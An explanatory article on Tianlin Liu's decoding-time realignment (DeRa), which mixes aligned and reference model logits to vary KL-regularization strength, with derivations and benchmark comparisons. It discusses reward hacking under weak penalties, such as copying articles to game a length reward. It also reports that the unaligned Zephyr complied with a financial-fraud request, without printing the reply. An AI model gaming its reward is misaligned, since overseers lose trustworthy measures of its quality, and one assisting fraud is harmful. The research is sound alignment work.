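# Tianlin Liu and decoding-time realignment of language models (DeRa)

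## Who is Tianlin Liu, and what problem was DeRa meant to solve?

Tianlin Liu is a machine-learning researcher and the first author of the 2024 paper that introduced decoding-time realignment, or DeRa. Developers train a chatbot's language model in stages, and the later stages push the model toward answers that people prefer. Developers normally set the strength of this push before training begins. DeRa lets them change it afterwards, while the model generates text, by mixing the outputs of two versions of the model, one from before the preference training and one from after.

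### Liu's career and publications

Liu finished a doctorate in 2024 at the University of Basel, in Ivan Dokmanić's research group. DeRa came out of an internship at Google DeepMind during the doctorate. Liu, Guo and colleagues presented the method in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna. The ten authors worked at Basel, Edinburgh, Paris-Saclay and Google.

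Liu also helped reproduce early OpenAI work. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) examined the code behind OpenAI's 2019 paper, its first on training language models from human feedback, and rebuilt it with current tools. The full text, which Hugging Face published in October 2023 before the post went to the ICLR 2024 blog track, shows that the original and rebuilt code produce nearly identical learning curves when models are trained to write with a given sentiment or to write descriptively.

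Liu wrote several later papers with Mathieu Blondel, the last-named author on DeRa. *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* (Roulet, Liu and colleagues, 2025) develops alternatives to the standard loss for next-token prediction, one of which raised accuracy on the ImageNet image-classification test from 76.87% to 77.56%. *Joint Learning of Energy-based Models and their Partition Function* (Sander, Roulet, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is about training energy-based models, which can score a whole output at once. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) then proves an exact correspondence between such models and ordinary next-token models. Liu's GitHub profile, liutianlin0121, lists Liu's current job as research scientist at Google DeepMind.

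### From next-token prediction to human preferences

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, the system draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

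Developers first train the model on a very large body of unlabelled text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The model becomes fluent and gains a good deal of knowledge, but it also picks up factual errors, biases and other unwanted behaviour, because it is trained to predict whatever the text contains.

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Experts write good responses to sample prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token method. The result is the reference model, written π^sft.

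Expert demonstrations are expensive. It is cheaper to show a person two responses and ask which is better, and people can supply such comparisons in bulk. Developers use them to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number r(x, y). A standard way of connecting numbers to comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Roulet and colleagues write as

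P(response A beats response B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A one-point lead means A should win about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the human choices.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then produces the aligned model by changing the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

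### The KL penalty and what β does

Chasing the score alone would be a mistake, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. OpenAI's 2019 descriptiveness task, for example, had only about 5,000 human labels behind it. So developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and training looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π^sft)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average difference between a response's log probability under the model in training and its log probability under the reference model, taken over many responses sampled from the model in training. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The regularization strength, β, sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

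The Hugging Face post works through a tiny case. The prompt is the word "usually" and the response is the three tokens ", he would". Before training, the two models agree and all the differences are zero. After one update the log-probabilities of the three tokens might have shifted by −0.3315, −0.0426 and +0.6351, which sum to 0.261. OpenAI's code started β at 0.15 on these tasks, so the penalty comes to about 0.04. If the reward model gave the response 0.4, training would count it as roughly 0.36. (The post prints the penalty with a plus sign, but a penalty has to come off the score.)

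If training could search over every possible distribution, the best one would be the reference model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A 90% and B 10%, and the reward model scores B one point higher. The optimum then gives B about 11% when β is 10, 23% when β is 1, and 99.96% when β is 0.1.

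That is fine if B really is better, but if the reward model is wrong about B, the low β makes the model always produce B because of a small scoring error. The example also shows that the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. OpenAI's code normalized rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 to keep their scale consistent across training.

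Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. The formula for the optimum relates a response's reward to the ratio between its probabilities under the aligned and reference models. Developers can therefore substitute that ratio for the reward and train the language model directly on the comparisons. They still have to choose β.

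### Too much regularization, or too little

If β is too high, the aligned model behaves much like the reference model, including its faults, and the preference training has little effect. Setting β too low can lead to reward hacking, in which the model scores well on the reward while getting worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues say the model becomes less coherent and worse at staying on topic.

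Huang, Liu and Von Werra ran into a similar problem when they tried OpenAI's summarization task. The reward went up, but the summaries showed clear overfitting, and they gave up on reproducing the original behaviour. They did not establish the cause, and they call the training brittle in general. In another test, they found that the optimizer, the routine that applies each update, takes more aggressive early steps in PyTorch than in the TensorFlow version OpenAI had used. With a larger model on the sentiment task, one run reached a KL divergence of 17.5, when the target was 6. So how far a model drifts does not depend only on the β in the settings.

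Liu and colleagues summarize early studies that measured the tradeoff as background to DeRa. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) found that letting the model move further from the SFT model raised reward but made the text less natural. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward takes four times the divergence.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) supplied the most useful result for choosing β, because they checked the reward against human judgments. They trained summarization models at different distances from the SFT model and asked labelers to judge the summaries. Quality improved with distance at first, then fell as the models overfitted the reward. Because the reward can keep rising after quality starts to fall, finding the best distance requires another measure, applied to models on both sides of it.

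### Why finding a good β was expensive

β is part of the training objective, so each value of β requires its own training run and produces a separate model. The standard approach was to train a model at each of several values and compare the results.

In the Hugging Face post, one summarization run took almost four days on a machine rented at $31.212 an hour, for a total of nearly $3,000. Trying five values of β would have cost close to $15,000, even with models that were small at the time and before paying anyone to read the output. Processor utilization was only around 30%, so a better implementation would have been cheaper. The cost grows with the size of the model and the number of values tried.

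OpenAI's 2019 code partly addressed the problem by adjusting β during training. It measured the KL divergence and nudged β up when the divergence was above a target and down when it was below. This makes runs more predictable, but someone still has to pick the target, and testing another target means training again.

Liu and colleagues wanted to explore the tradeoff using a single aligned model. With DeRa, a developer trains once at some β, then imitates training at other strengths by combining that model's next-token scores with those of the reference model. The developer can also set a different strength for each user or task.

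### Do developers still use KL penalties?

The KL penalty is now used beyond the setting it came from. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call it ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models, and Blondel and colleagues describe the KL-regularized objective as the common formulation. The reward has changed, though, because much of the recent work trains models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no learned reward model is necessary.

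A weak penalty seems to suit that kind of training. Shah and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. In the configurations that trained stably, lower values did better. This is roughly what one would expect: a checker that compares the final answer with the correct one is harder to fool than a network imitating human taste, so there is less for the penalty to protect against. Some researchers go further. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud titled a 2025 paper *Ignore the KL Penalty!*

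The penalty did help when training was asynchronous, meaning that the responses came from an older copy of the model than the one being updated. Large runs often work this way to save time. With β at only 0.005, two common versions of the penalty kept training stable, while runs without a penalty became unstable. Even then, periodically resetting the reference model can close the gap instead.

All of this comes from open models and open-source training code, so it provides little evidence about what the largest companies do with their own systems. Mathematics with checkable answers is also very different from the summaries and conversations for which RLHF developers first needed to tune β.

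In the same experiments, Shah and colleagues found a complication that matters for DeRa. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so training code estimates it from samples, and the way it does so changes what the model learns. They compared two popular estimators, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss that training minimizes. Only one of the four combinations, the plain log-ratio in the reward, pushes the model in the correct direction on average. Placing the same log-ratio in the loss adds noise but no average pull toward the reference model, whatever β is. The version used by the popular algorithm GRPO trains stably but follows a different objective from the stated one. On Qwen at β = 0.05, the correct combination outperformed GRPO's version by a relative average of 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science questions outside the training subject.

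Two training runs can therefore use the same β but differ in how strongly they keep the model close to its reference. DeRa's mathematics assumes a model that has solved the KL-regularized problem at a known β, which is doubtful for a model trained with one of the faulty combinations.

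## How does DeRa change alignment strength without retraining?

If the aligned model is the exact optimum of the KL-regularized problem at strength β, the optimum at any other strength can be calculated from the aligned model and the reference model, with no reward model or further training. DeRa only approximates this result because it works one token at a time, whereas the calculation applies to whole responses, and because the training that produces the aligned model never quite reaches the optimum.

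### The derivation

Written as a formula, the optimum described earlier gives response y to prompt x the probability

π_β(y | x) = π^sft(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalizer Z(x) is the sum of π^sft(y′ | x) · exp(r(x, y′)/β) over every possible response y′. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y)/β = log[π_β(y | x) / π^sft(y | x)] + log Z(x)

Putting this reward back into the training objective shows why π_β is the best model. For any candidate model π, average reward minus the KL penalty comes to

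β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term is the same for every π, and the second is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β maximizes the objective.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the same objective as approximate Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Changing the strength from β to β/λ raises the evidence to the power λ, much as if the same evidence had been observed λ times.

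Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built DPO on the reward equation. Liu and colleagues put it to a different use. At strength β/λ, the optimum has λ · r/β in the exponent instead of r/β. Multiplying the reward equation by λ and exponentiating turns that into

[π_β(y | x) / π^sft(y | x)]^λ · Z(x)^λ

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model. But it depends only on the prompt, so Z(x)^λ multiplies the weight of every response equally and cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. That leaves

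π_{β/λ}(y | x) ∝ π^sft(y | x)^(1−λ) · π_β(y | x)^λ

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is a geometric mixture of the two models, and λ sets the exponents.

The earlier example with two possible responses gives a quick check. The reference model gave B a probability of 10%, and training at β = 1 raised it to 23%. Setting λ = 10 in the mixture raises it to 99.96%, the same as training at β = 0.1. The calculation needs only the two models' probabilities.

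### Mixing one token at a time

Normalizing the mixture still requires a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^450 responses of 100 tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the same exponents to the next-token probabilities, where the sum runs over only the vocabulary.

This token-level approximation has a very simple form. A model's last layer produces a logit for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Proposition 1 in the paper states that DeRa's next-token probabilities are

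softmax[λ · aligned logits + (1 − λ) · reference logits]

Each model's probability for a token is exp(logit) divided by a constant that is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Raising the two models' probabilities to the powers λ and 1 − λ and multiplying them is therefore equivalent to adding their logits with those weights, because the constants cancel when the result is rescaled to sum to 1.

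Generating a response is then a loop:

1. Run both models on the prompt and the response so far, to get one list of logits from each.
2. Multiply the aligned logits by λ and the reference logits by 1 − λ, and add the two lists.
3. Apply softmax and draw a token from the resulting probabilities.
4. Append the token to the response, and go back to step 1 unless it is the end-of-response marker.

Both models continue the same text, even when it includes tokens that one of them would almost never have produced alone. They need a common vocabulary because step 2 adds their logits token by token. Liu and colleagues note that the reference model can be a pretrained model instead of an SFT model.

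DeRa needs a second model, which Liu and colleagues estimate doubles decoding time and memory compared with standard decoding. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the same estimate in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*. Two 7-billion-parameter models stored at 16 bits per parameter take about 28 gigabytes for the weights alone. Liu and colleagues loaded their 7-billion-parameter chat models at 4 bits to save memory. At λ = 0 or λ = 1, one model has weight zero, so only the other needs to run. Some variants use less time or memory, including one that averages the models' weights and loses some quality.

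### What different values of λ do

If a vocabulary has two tokens, with logits (2, 0) in the reference model and (0, 2) in the aligned model, the first token is much more probable under the reference model and the second is much more probable under the aligned model.

| λ | Nominal strength β/λ | Combined logits | Probability of the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | (2, 0) | 0.119 |
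| 1/2 | 2β | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| 1 | β | (0, 2) | 0.881 |
| 2 | β/2 | (−2, 4) | 0.998 |

At λ = 0 DeRa reproduces the reference model, and at λ = 1 it reproduces the aligned model. The paper mistakenly gives the strength at λ = 1 as 1, but it should be β, since β/1 = β. The gap between the two logits grows by 4 for every unit of λ, so the log-odds increase linearly while the probability levels off near 1.

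When λ is between 0 and 1, DeRa interpolates between the two models, and a token needs some probability under both. If the reference model gives a token 50% and the aligned model gives it 0.01%, its weight at λ = 1/2 is the square root of 0.5 × 0.0001, or about 0.7% before rescaling. An ordinary average would give it 25%. A modest amount of alignment can therefore suppress a token that is very unlikely under the aligned model.

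When λ is above 1, the reference model's exponent is negative and DeRa extrapolates, extending the change made by training in the same direction beyond what the aligned model learned. Liu and colleagues tested values of λ up to 10 in their main experiments.

### What the token-level rule leaves out

A small invented example shows the difference between mixing whole responses and mixing tokens. Each response has two tokens, each either a or b, and the reference model gives each of the four possible responses a probability of 25%. The reward is 1 for "aa" and 0 for the others, and β is 1. The aligned model is the exact optimum, so it gives "aa" a probability of e/(e + 3), or about 0.475.

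At λ = 2, the exact probability of "aa" is e²/(e² + 3), or 0.711. DeRa gives 0.683, the product of the probabilities at each step. It raises the probability of starting with "a" from 65.0% in the aligned model to 77.6%, and the probability of a second "a" after the first from 73.1% to 88.1%.

At λ = 0.5, the exact figure is 0.355 and DeRa gives 0.359. Both of DeRa's figures are slightly too close to the aligned model's 0.475.

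The whole error comes from the first token. The exact rule at λ = 2 starts with a 80.7% of the time, and from there the two methods agree. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove what is missing for the simpler problem of raising one model's probabilities to a power, and the same steps work for a mixture of two. The exact weight of a token is DeRa's weight times an extra factor:

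the sum, over every way the response can continue after that token, of π^sft(continuation)^(1−λ) · π_β(continuation)^λ

In the example at λ = 2, this factor is 1.214 after token a and exactly 1 after token b. Multiplying DeRa's first-token weights by these factors gives the correct 80.7%. The factor is 1 whenever the two models assign the same probabilities to everything that can follow. If their probabilities differ, the factor is above 1 for λ above 1 and below 1 for λ between 0 and 1. Nothing can follow the last token, so DeRa makes no error there.

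The aligned model was trained on rewards for complete responses, so its logits already account for what may follow each token, but only at strength β. Blondel and colleagues show that the exact logit of a token is its immediate reward plus the "soft value" of everything that can come after it. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for a model with a reference: average exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations, take the logarithm and multiply by β. Measured in units of β, the soft value of starting with *a* in the example is log((e + 1)/2), or 0.620. DeRa at λ = 2 doubles that to 1.240, but the correct figure at strength β/2 is log((e² + 1)/2), or 1.434, because doubling a reward more than doubles the logarithm of its average exponential.

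The error can even change which token is most likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) makes this point about low-temperature sampling, a standard way to make a model's output less random. DeRa with a uniform reference model is equivalent to sampling from the aligned model at temperature 1/λ. In the paper's example, the response "ab" has probability 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has zero. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses ranks a first as the opening token, with a weight of 0.160 against 0.125 for b. Squaring the first-token probabilities instead ranks b first, with 0.25 against 0.16 for a. (The printed probabilities add up to 0.9, but rescaling them changes neither comparison.) The token-level rule ranks b first because it adds up the probabilities of b's two continuations before squaring, even though the most likely single response begins with a.

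Each token's probabilities have their own normalizer. According to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the two rules coincide for a single model only if the product of these normalizers along a response is the same for every response, which almost never happens in a real model.

The missing factor can be estimated. Ji and colleagues take the most likely candidates for the next token, generate several completions after each one and use the completions' probabilities to correct the weights. Karan and Du instead repeatedly rewrite parts of a response and accept or reject each change, which Ji and colleagues report takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on a mathematics benchmark. DeRa omits the factor, which introduces an error. The algebra does not determine how large this error is over a response of several hundred tokens, but Liu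 and colleagues found that DeRa generally agreed well with retrained models on summarization.

### The aligned model is not the exact optimum

The second source of error is training. The derivation finds the best of all possible distributions, but a real aligned model is a neural network with limited capacity, trained for a limited time. As the rewritten objective shows, training amounts to reducing KL(π ‖ π_β), and some of that divergence always remains.

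Blondel and colleagues show that the remaining divergence is at most 2T times the largest error in any logit, where T is the maximum length of a response. With a maximum of 100 tokens and no logit off by more than 0.01, the bound is 2. This is a worst case, but the bound grows with length. They also point out that the network's task is difficult because it must estimate the value of all possible futures from only the text so far.

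DeRa multiplies the aligned model's logits by λ, which also scales their errors, shrinking them in interpolation and magnifying them in extrapolation. Suppose training raised one token's probability from 50% to 60% and accidentally raised a very unlikely token's from 0.01% to 0.1%. At λ = 5, the first token's weight is 0.5 × 1.2⁵, or 1.24, and the second's is 0.0001 × 10⁵, or 10. DeRa would now choose the second token eight times as often as the first, although the aligned model produces it once in a thousand times. This is the intended effect of a weak penalty if the tenfold increase reflected a real difference in reward, but if the increase was noise, the output will be nonsense. A model retrained at β/5 would also have errors, but they would not be the first model's errors multiplied by five.

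### Models trained without a KL penalty

Many fine-tuned models were trained without a KL penalty, or with one that worked incorrectly. DeRa's formula is still meaningful for them because of an argument by Rafailov and colleagues.

Take any fine-tuned model π, choose any positive β, and define a reward as

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π^sft(y | x)]

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives π^sft times π/π^sft, which is π, with a normalizer of 1. So every fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward, provided the reference model gives a nonzero probability to everything the fine-tuned model can write. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward leaves the optimum unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward is equivalent in this sense to one of the form above.

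*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) relies on this argument to combine models of different sizes, with the same token-level approximation as DeRa. Some of its models had only supervised fine-tuning, such as Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Zhu and colleagues mix a model that reasons at length with a version fine-tuned on short solutions. The implicit reward is something like brevity, and λ controls how long the model reasons.

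In such cases β/λ has no absolute meaning, because the β in the implicit reward is arbitrary. Making β ten times larger makes the reward ten times larger and gives the same model. Mitchell and colleagues absorb β into the reward. λ still determines the relative change, so λ = 2 halves the regularization strength whatever value of β is chosen.

The argument is also close to a tautology. It removes the training error, though not the token-level error, by defining the reward as whatever the model ended up doing, including overfitting and accidents. At λ = 2, DeRa strengthens all of this behavior, even the unwanted parts. And if training had no β, there is no run at β/2 to compare DeRa with. A developer can still use λ to adjust alignment strength, but has to judge each setting by its output.

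### Several rewards at once

Liu and colleagues extend the derivation to several rewards in an appendix. Suppose a developer has trained K models separately from the same reference model, all at strength β, each on its own reward: one for helpfulness, say, and one for harmlessness. The developer now wants the optimum for the weighted sum λ₁r₁ + … + λ_K r_K. Solving for each reward and substituting as before, the unknown normalizers cancel again, and the result is

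π(y | x) ∝ π^sft(y | x)^(1−Λ) · π₁(y | x)^λ₁ · … · π_K(y | x)^λ_K

where Λ is the sum of the weights. In the token-level version, each aligned model's logits get the weight λᵢ and the reference logits get 1 − Λ. With two rewards at weight 1/2 each, the reference model drops out and the mixture is the geometric mean of the two aligned models. Giving both rewards their full weight of 1 leaves the reference model with a weight of −1, so even this natural choice is an extrapolation.

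Liu and colleagues report no experiments with this formula. It generally requires running K + 1 models for every token.

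## How closely does DeRa match a retrained model?

Liu and colleagues expected DeRa to score close to a retrained model, though not to match it exactly. They expected this to be enough for a developer to choose β with DeRa, and then either use the mixture itself or retrain at a few promising strengths. The published tests mostly support this for λ between 0 and 1. The evidence is mixed above 1, and in later tests by other researchers DeRa sometimes scored much better or much worse than a model retrained at the same nominal strength.

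### Rewarding summaries for their length

In the simplest test, Liu and colleagues wrote the reward by hand, giving a summary 0 if its length fell between 40 and 50 and −1 otherwise. They fine-tuned T5-small, a small Google language model, on XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries. They then trained it on the length reward using PPO at β = 0.1, and retrained it at other strengths, covering values of λ up to 2.

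The reward rose with λ for both DeRa and the retrained models, and at each λ their summaries had a similar spread of lengths. The reward depends on the complete summary, so this is a reasonable test of a method that works one token at a time.

But summary quality fell as λ increased. PaLM 2, a much larger Google model acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to the SFT model's less often. A length reward is easy to exploit because a model can copy the article and cut it off anywhere in the rewarded range. DeRa's summaries got worse along with the retrained models', which is useful because a developer sweeping λ wants to detect reward hacking before training another model.

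### Summarizing Reddit posts

For a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues used Reddit posts and the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. They trained T5-Large, a bigger model from the same family, at β = 0.1 with a policy-gradient method, a simpler relative of PPO. A second T5-Large served as the reward model. They ran DeRa at six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to β values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained models at those β values for comparison.

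Each model summarized 1,000 test posts. PaLM 2 then chose the better of two summaries, shown in random order so that a preference for the first or second position would not favor either model.

DeRa beat the aligned model at some values of λ above 1, which suggested that β = 0.1 was too high, and the retrained models confirmed this. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO, using the same task, model size and β, DeRa did better at λ below 1, so this time β was too low. A developer who copies β from someone else's paper could therefore easily get it wrong.

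In the main text, Liu and colleagues say that DeRa and the retrained models generally agree well, even above λ = 1. An appendix reports a less favorable result for pairwise accuracy, which is how often a model assigns a higher average log probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. DeRa and the retrained models were close at small λ, but the gap grew as λ increased. Liu and colleagues say this is expected, because when λ is above 1 the mixture "fails to be a good approximator".

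Both results can be right. The judge evaluates only what the models write, and two models can write equally good summaries while assigning quite different probabilities to a pair of summaries that neither wrote. The win rate is probably more relevant for choosing β, but pairwise accuracy is a more direct test of the probabilities that DeRa is supposed to reproduce, and extrapolation did worse on that test.

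The win rates are also fairly imprecise. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points from the choice of posts alone. The paper's text and captions describe no error bars or repeated training runs, and no humans judged the outputs.

Liu and colleagues do not report a measured KL divergence in any of the experiments. They plot reward, win rate or accuracy against λ and use β/λ as a proxy for distance from the reference model. It is therefore unknown whether DeRa at λ = 5 moved as far from the SFT model as the model retrained at β = 0.02 did, or in the same direction.

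### Two demonstrations without retrained models

Liu and colleagues also applied DeRa to Zephyr-7b, an open chat model whose developers had released both the SFT version and a version trained with DPO at β = 0.1. They gave it a request for help with financial fraud. At λ = 0 the model complied, and at λ = 1/6 it disapproved of crime but went on to offer a general overview. It refused and warned of the legal consequences at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but the words ran together and the text began to fall apart. (The main text lists the settings as 0, 1/6, 1, 5 and 100, which does not match the figure.)

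To generate these samples, the sampler kept only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, then dropped the least likely of those. This removes many of the improbable tokens whose probabilities extrapolation can inflate, but the text at λ = 10 was still garbled.

The other demonstration was about hallucination, meaning content that a model makes up. A PaLM 2 model had to turn a list of arguments for and against a proposal into natural prose without adding anything. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels of hallucination, and it ranked a faithful rewrite above an unfaithful one 98.6% of the time. They then aligned the rewriting model at β = 0.1, using only 60 training examples. (The paper gives 1,888 labeled examples for the reward model, but the three splits, of 723, 242 and 223, add up to 1,188, so the total is probably a typing error.)

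The paper's example is about forgiving student loans. At λ = 0.011, the model added a claim that was not among the two arguments it was given, that student debt hits low-income borrowers hardest. At λ = 2, it used only those two arguments. At λ = 5, it copied them word for word, with stray characters in between. Liu and colleagues describe a prompt for an automatic hallucination judge but give no hallucination rates for any λ.

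Both demonstrations show that λ changes behavior in the intended direction and that very high values garble the text. Neither includes a retrained model, so they cannot show whether DeRa causes the garbling or a model retrained with such a weak penalty would also produce it.

### Choosing a new β for Zephyr

Liu and colleagues then used DeRa as a developer might, running Zephyr at λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 on MT-Bench, a set of 160 chat questions across eight subject areas. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10. The score was near its maximum at λ = 1, so weakening the penalty offered little, but it was nearly as high at λ = 0.5. Because preference training often damages mathematical ability, they guessed that a model with a stronger penalty would chat about as well and do better at mathematics.

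To check, they retrained Zephyr at β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original. They also ran the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which include GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 36.47 | 43.58 | 59.78 |
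| Original Zephyr, β = 0.1 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 59.23 |
| Retrained Zephyr, β = 0.2 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.55 |

The retrained model recovered almost three quarters of the score that the original had lost on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and kept about 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA. Its higher average comes entirely from GSM8K. On the other five tests, it averages 67.9, compared with 68.5 for the original.

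These scores support the choice of β = 0.2, but they all come from a retrained model, not DeRa decoding. The paper used DeRa to show that MT-Bench scores hardly changed between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The expectation that mathematics would improve came from earlier findings about alignment training. The paper does not report running DeRa on GSM8K at λ = 0.5, which would have been a direct test.

Liu's model card for a Zephyr model trained at this strength, *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2*, lists one random seed and three passes through the data. With β fixed at 0.2, the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses more than tripled between step 500 and the end of training, from 1.24 to 4.11. Over the same period, the loss on held-out comparisons rose from 0.53 to 0.79, a sign of overfitting, and accuracy barely changed.

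A developer who stopped after 500 steps would therefore have a noticeably different model at the same β, and DeRa could not match both.

### DeRa at λ = 2 on newer models

Zhu and colleagues tested their own realignment methods against DeRa. They trained four open models with DPO and compared each with DeRa at λ = 2. Two of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measure the percentage of prompts on which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a baseline answer. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are corrected for length because judge models tend to favor longer answers.

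| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, DeRa | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, DeRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.16 | 28.63 | 26.2 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.20 | 36.53 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.44 | 4.50 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.38 | 4.50 | 15.6 | 9.9 |

With the two larger models, DeRa gained 8 to 13 points on both benchmarks, and its MT-Bench scores also rose. The results for the two smaller models are harder to trust because their AlpacaEval 2 scores are identical, 4.50 with the length correction and 4.97 without it, which looks like a copying error. The Llama score is more suspicious, since DeRa with that model beat DPO by 8 points on Arena-Hard. But the same mixture scored slightly below even the SFT model on MT-Bench, so something may have gone wrong with the mixture itself.

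The table has no retrained models, but a separate experiment in the same paper includes one. Zhu and colleagues tried several DPO settings on Qwen2.5-7B, and the run at β = 0.01 with the lower of two learning rates has exactly the same scores as the DPO model in the table. With the same learning rate, they also trained at β = 0.005, the strength DeRa should imitate at λ = 2.

The model retrained at β = 0.005 scored 26.94 on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.7 on Arena-Hard, while DeRa scored 36.53 and 58.0. Halving β in training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by less than 2 points, while DeRa raised it by more than 11. Zhu and colleagues do not comment on this difference. DeRa produced the better chatbot by these measures but was a poor predictor of the retrained one, so a developer who chose that β because of DeRa's score would have ended up with a lower-scoring model than expected.

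The likely reason is that the DPO runs stopped well short of the optimum. They made only one pass through the data at a low learning rate, which left little time for a change in β to take effect. The learning rate mattered much more, and raising it tenfold at β = 0.005 cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.94 to 6.09. DeRa doubles the first run's shift, even if retraining at half the penalty would barely have increased it.

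This comparison uses one pair of runs, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, comes from the same family as the model. Zhu and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so their scores are little evidence about the rest of the distribution.

### Image models

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, carried the idea over to diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step the model draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution. DeRaDiff applies DeRa's exponents to the Gaussians of the reference and aligned models, and the result is another Gaussian. If the two have the same variance, the mixture keeps that variance and its mean is

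(1 − λ) · reference mean + λ · aligned mean

These are the weights that DeRa gives to logits, and mixing single steps instead of whole images is likewise an approximation.

Manujith and colleagues have made the most systematic comparison with retraining so far. They trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with a version of DPO at six strengths (β = 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000). They used each model in turn as the "anchor", the aligned model from which DeRaDiff estimated the other five. They generated images for 500 prompts and scored them with PickScore and HPS v2, which predict human preferences, and CLIP, which measures how well an image fits its caption. They did the same with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

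For λ up to 1, the average error was below 0.5% of the mean score on every measure for both models. On SDXL it was 0.15% for PickScore, 0.26% for HPS and 0.43% for CLIP. For λ above 1, the SDXL errors were 2.1%, 1.4% and 1.3%, respectively.

Percentages of the mean are flattering here, because the scores hardly vary with β. These are the SDXL results with the β = 2,000 model as the anchor:

| β | λ | PickScore, retrained | PickScore, DeRaDiff | HPS, retrained | HPS, DeRaDiff |
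|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 | 0.2869 | 0.2852 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | 0.2919 | 0.2918 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 | 0.2921 | 0.2921 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.2916 | 0.2911 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.2910 | 0.2902 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 | 0.2903 | 0.2897 |

From β = 1,000 to β = 10,000, the retrained models' PickScores vary by only 0.0006, from 0.2308 to 0.2314. DeRaDiff's estimate for β = 1,000 is off by 0.0018, three times that range. As a result, DeRaDiff ranks β = 1,000 below β = 10,000, although the model retrained at β = 1,000 scores highest of the six. A developer who relied on DeRaDiff's estimates would choose β = 2,000, where the retrained model scores only 0.0001 below the best.

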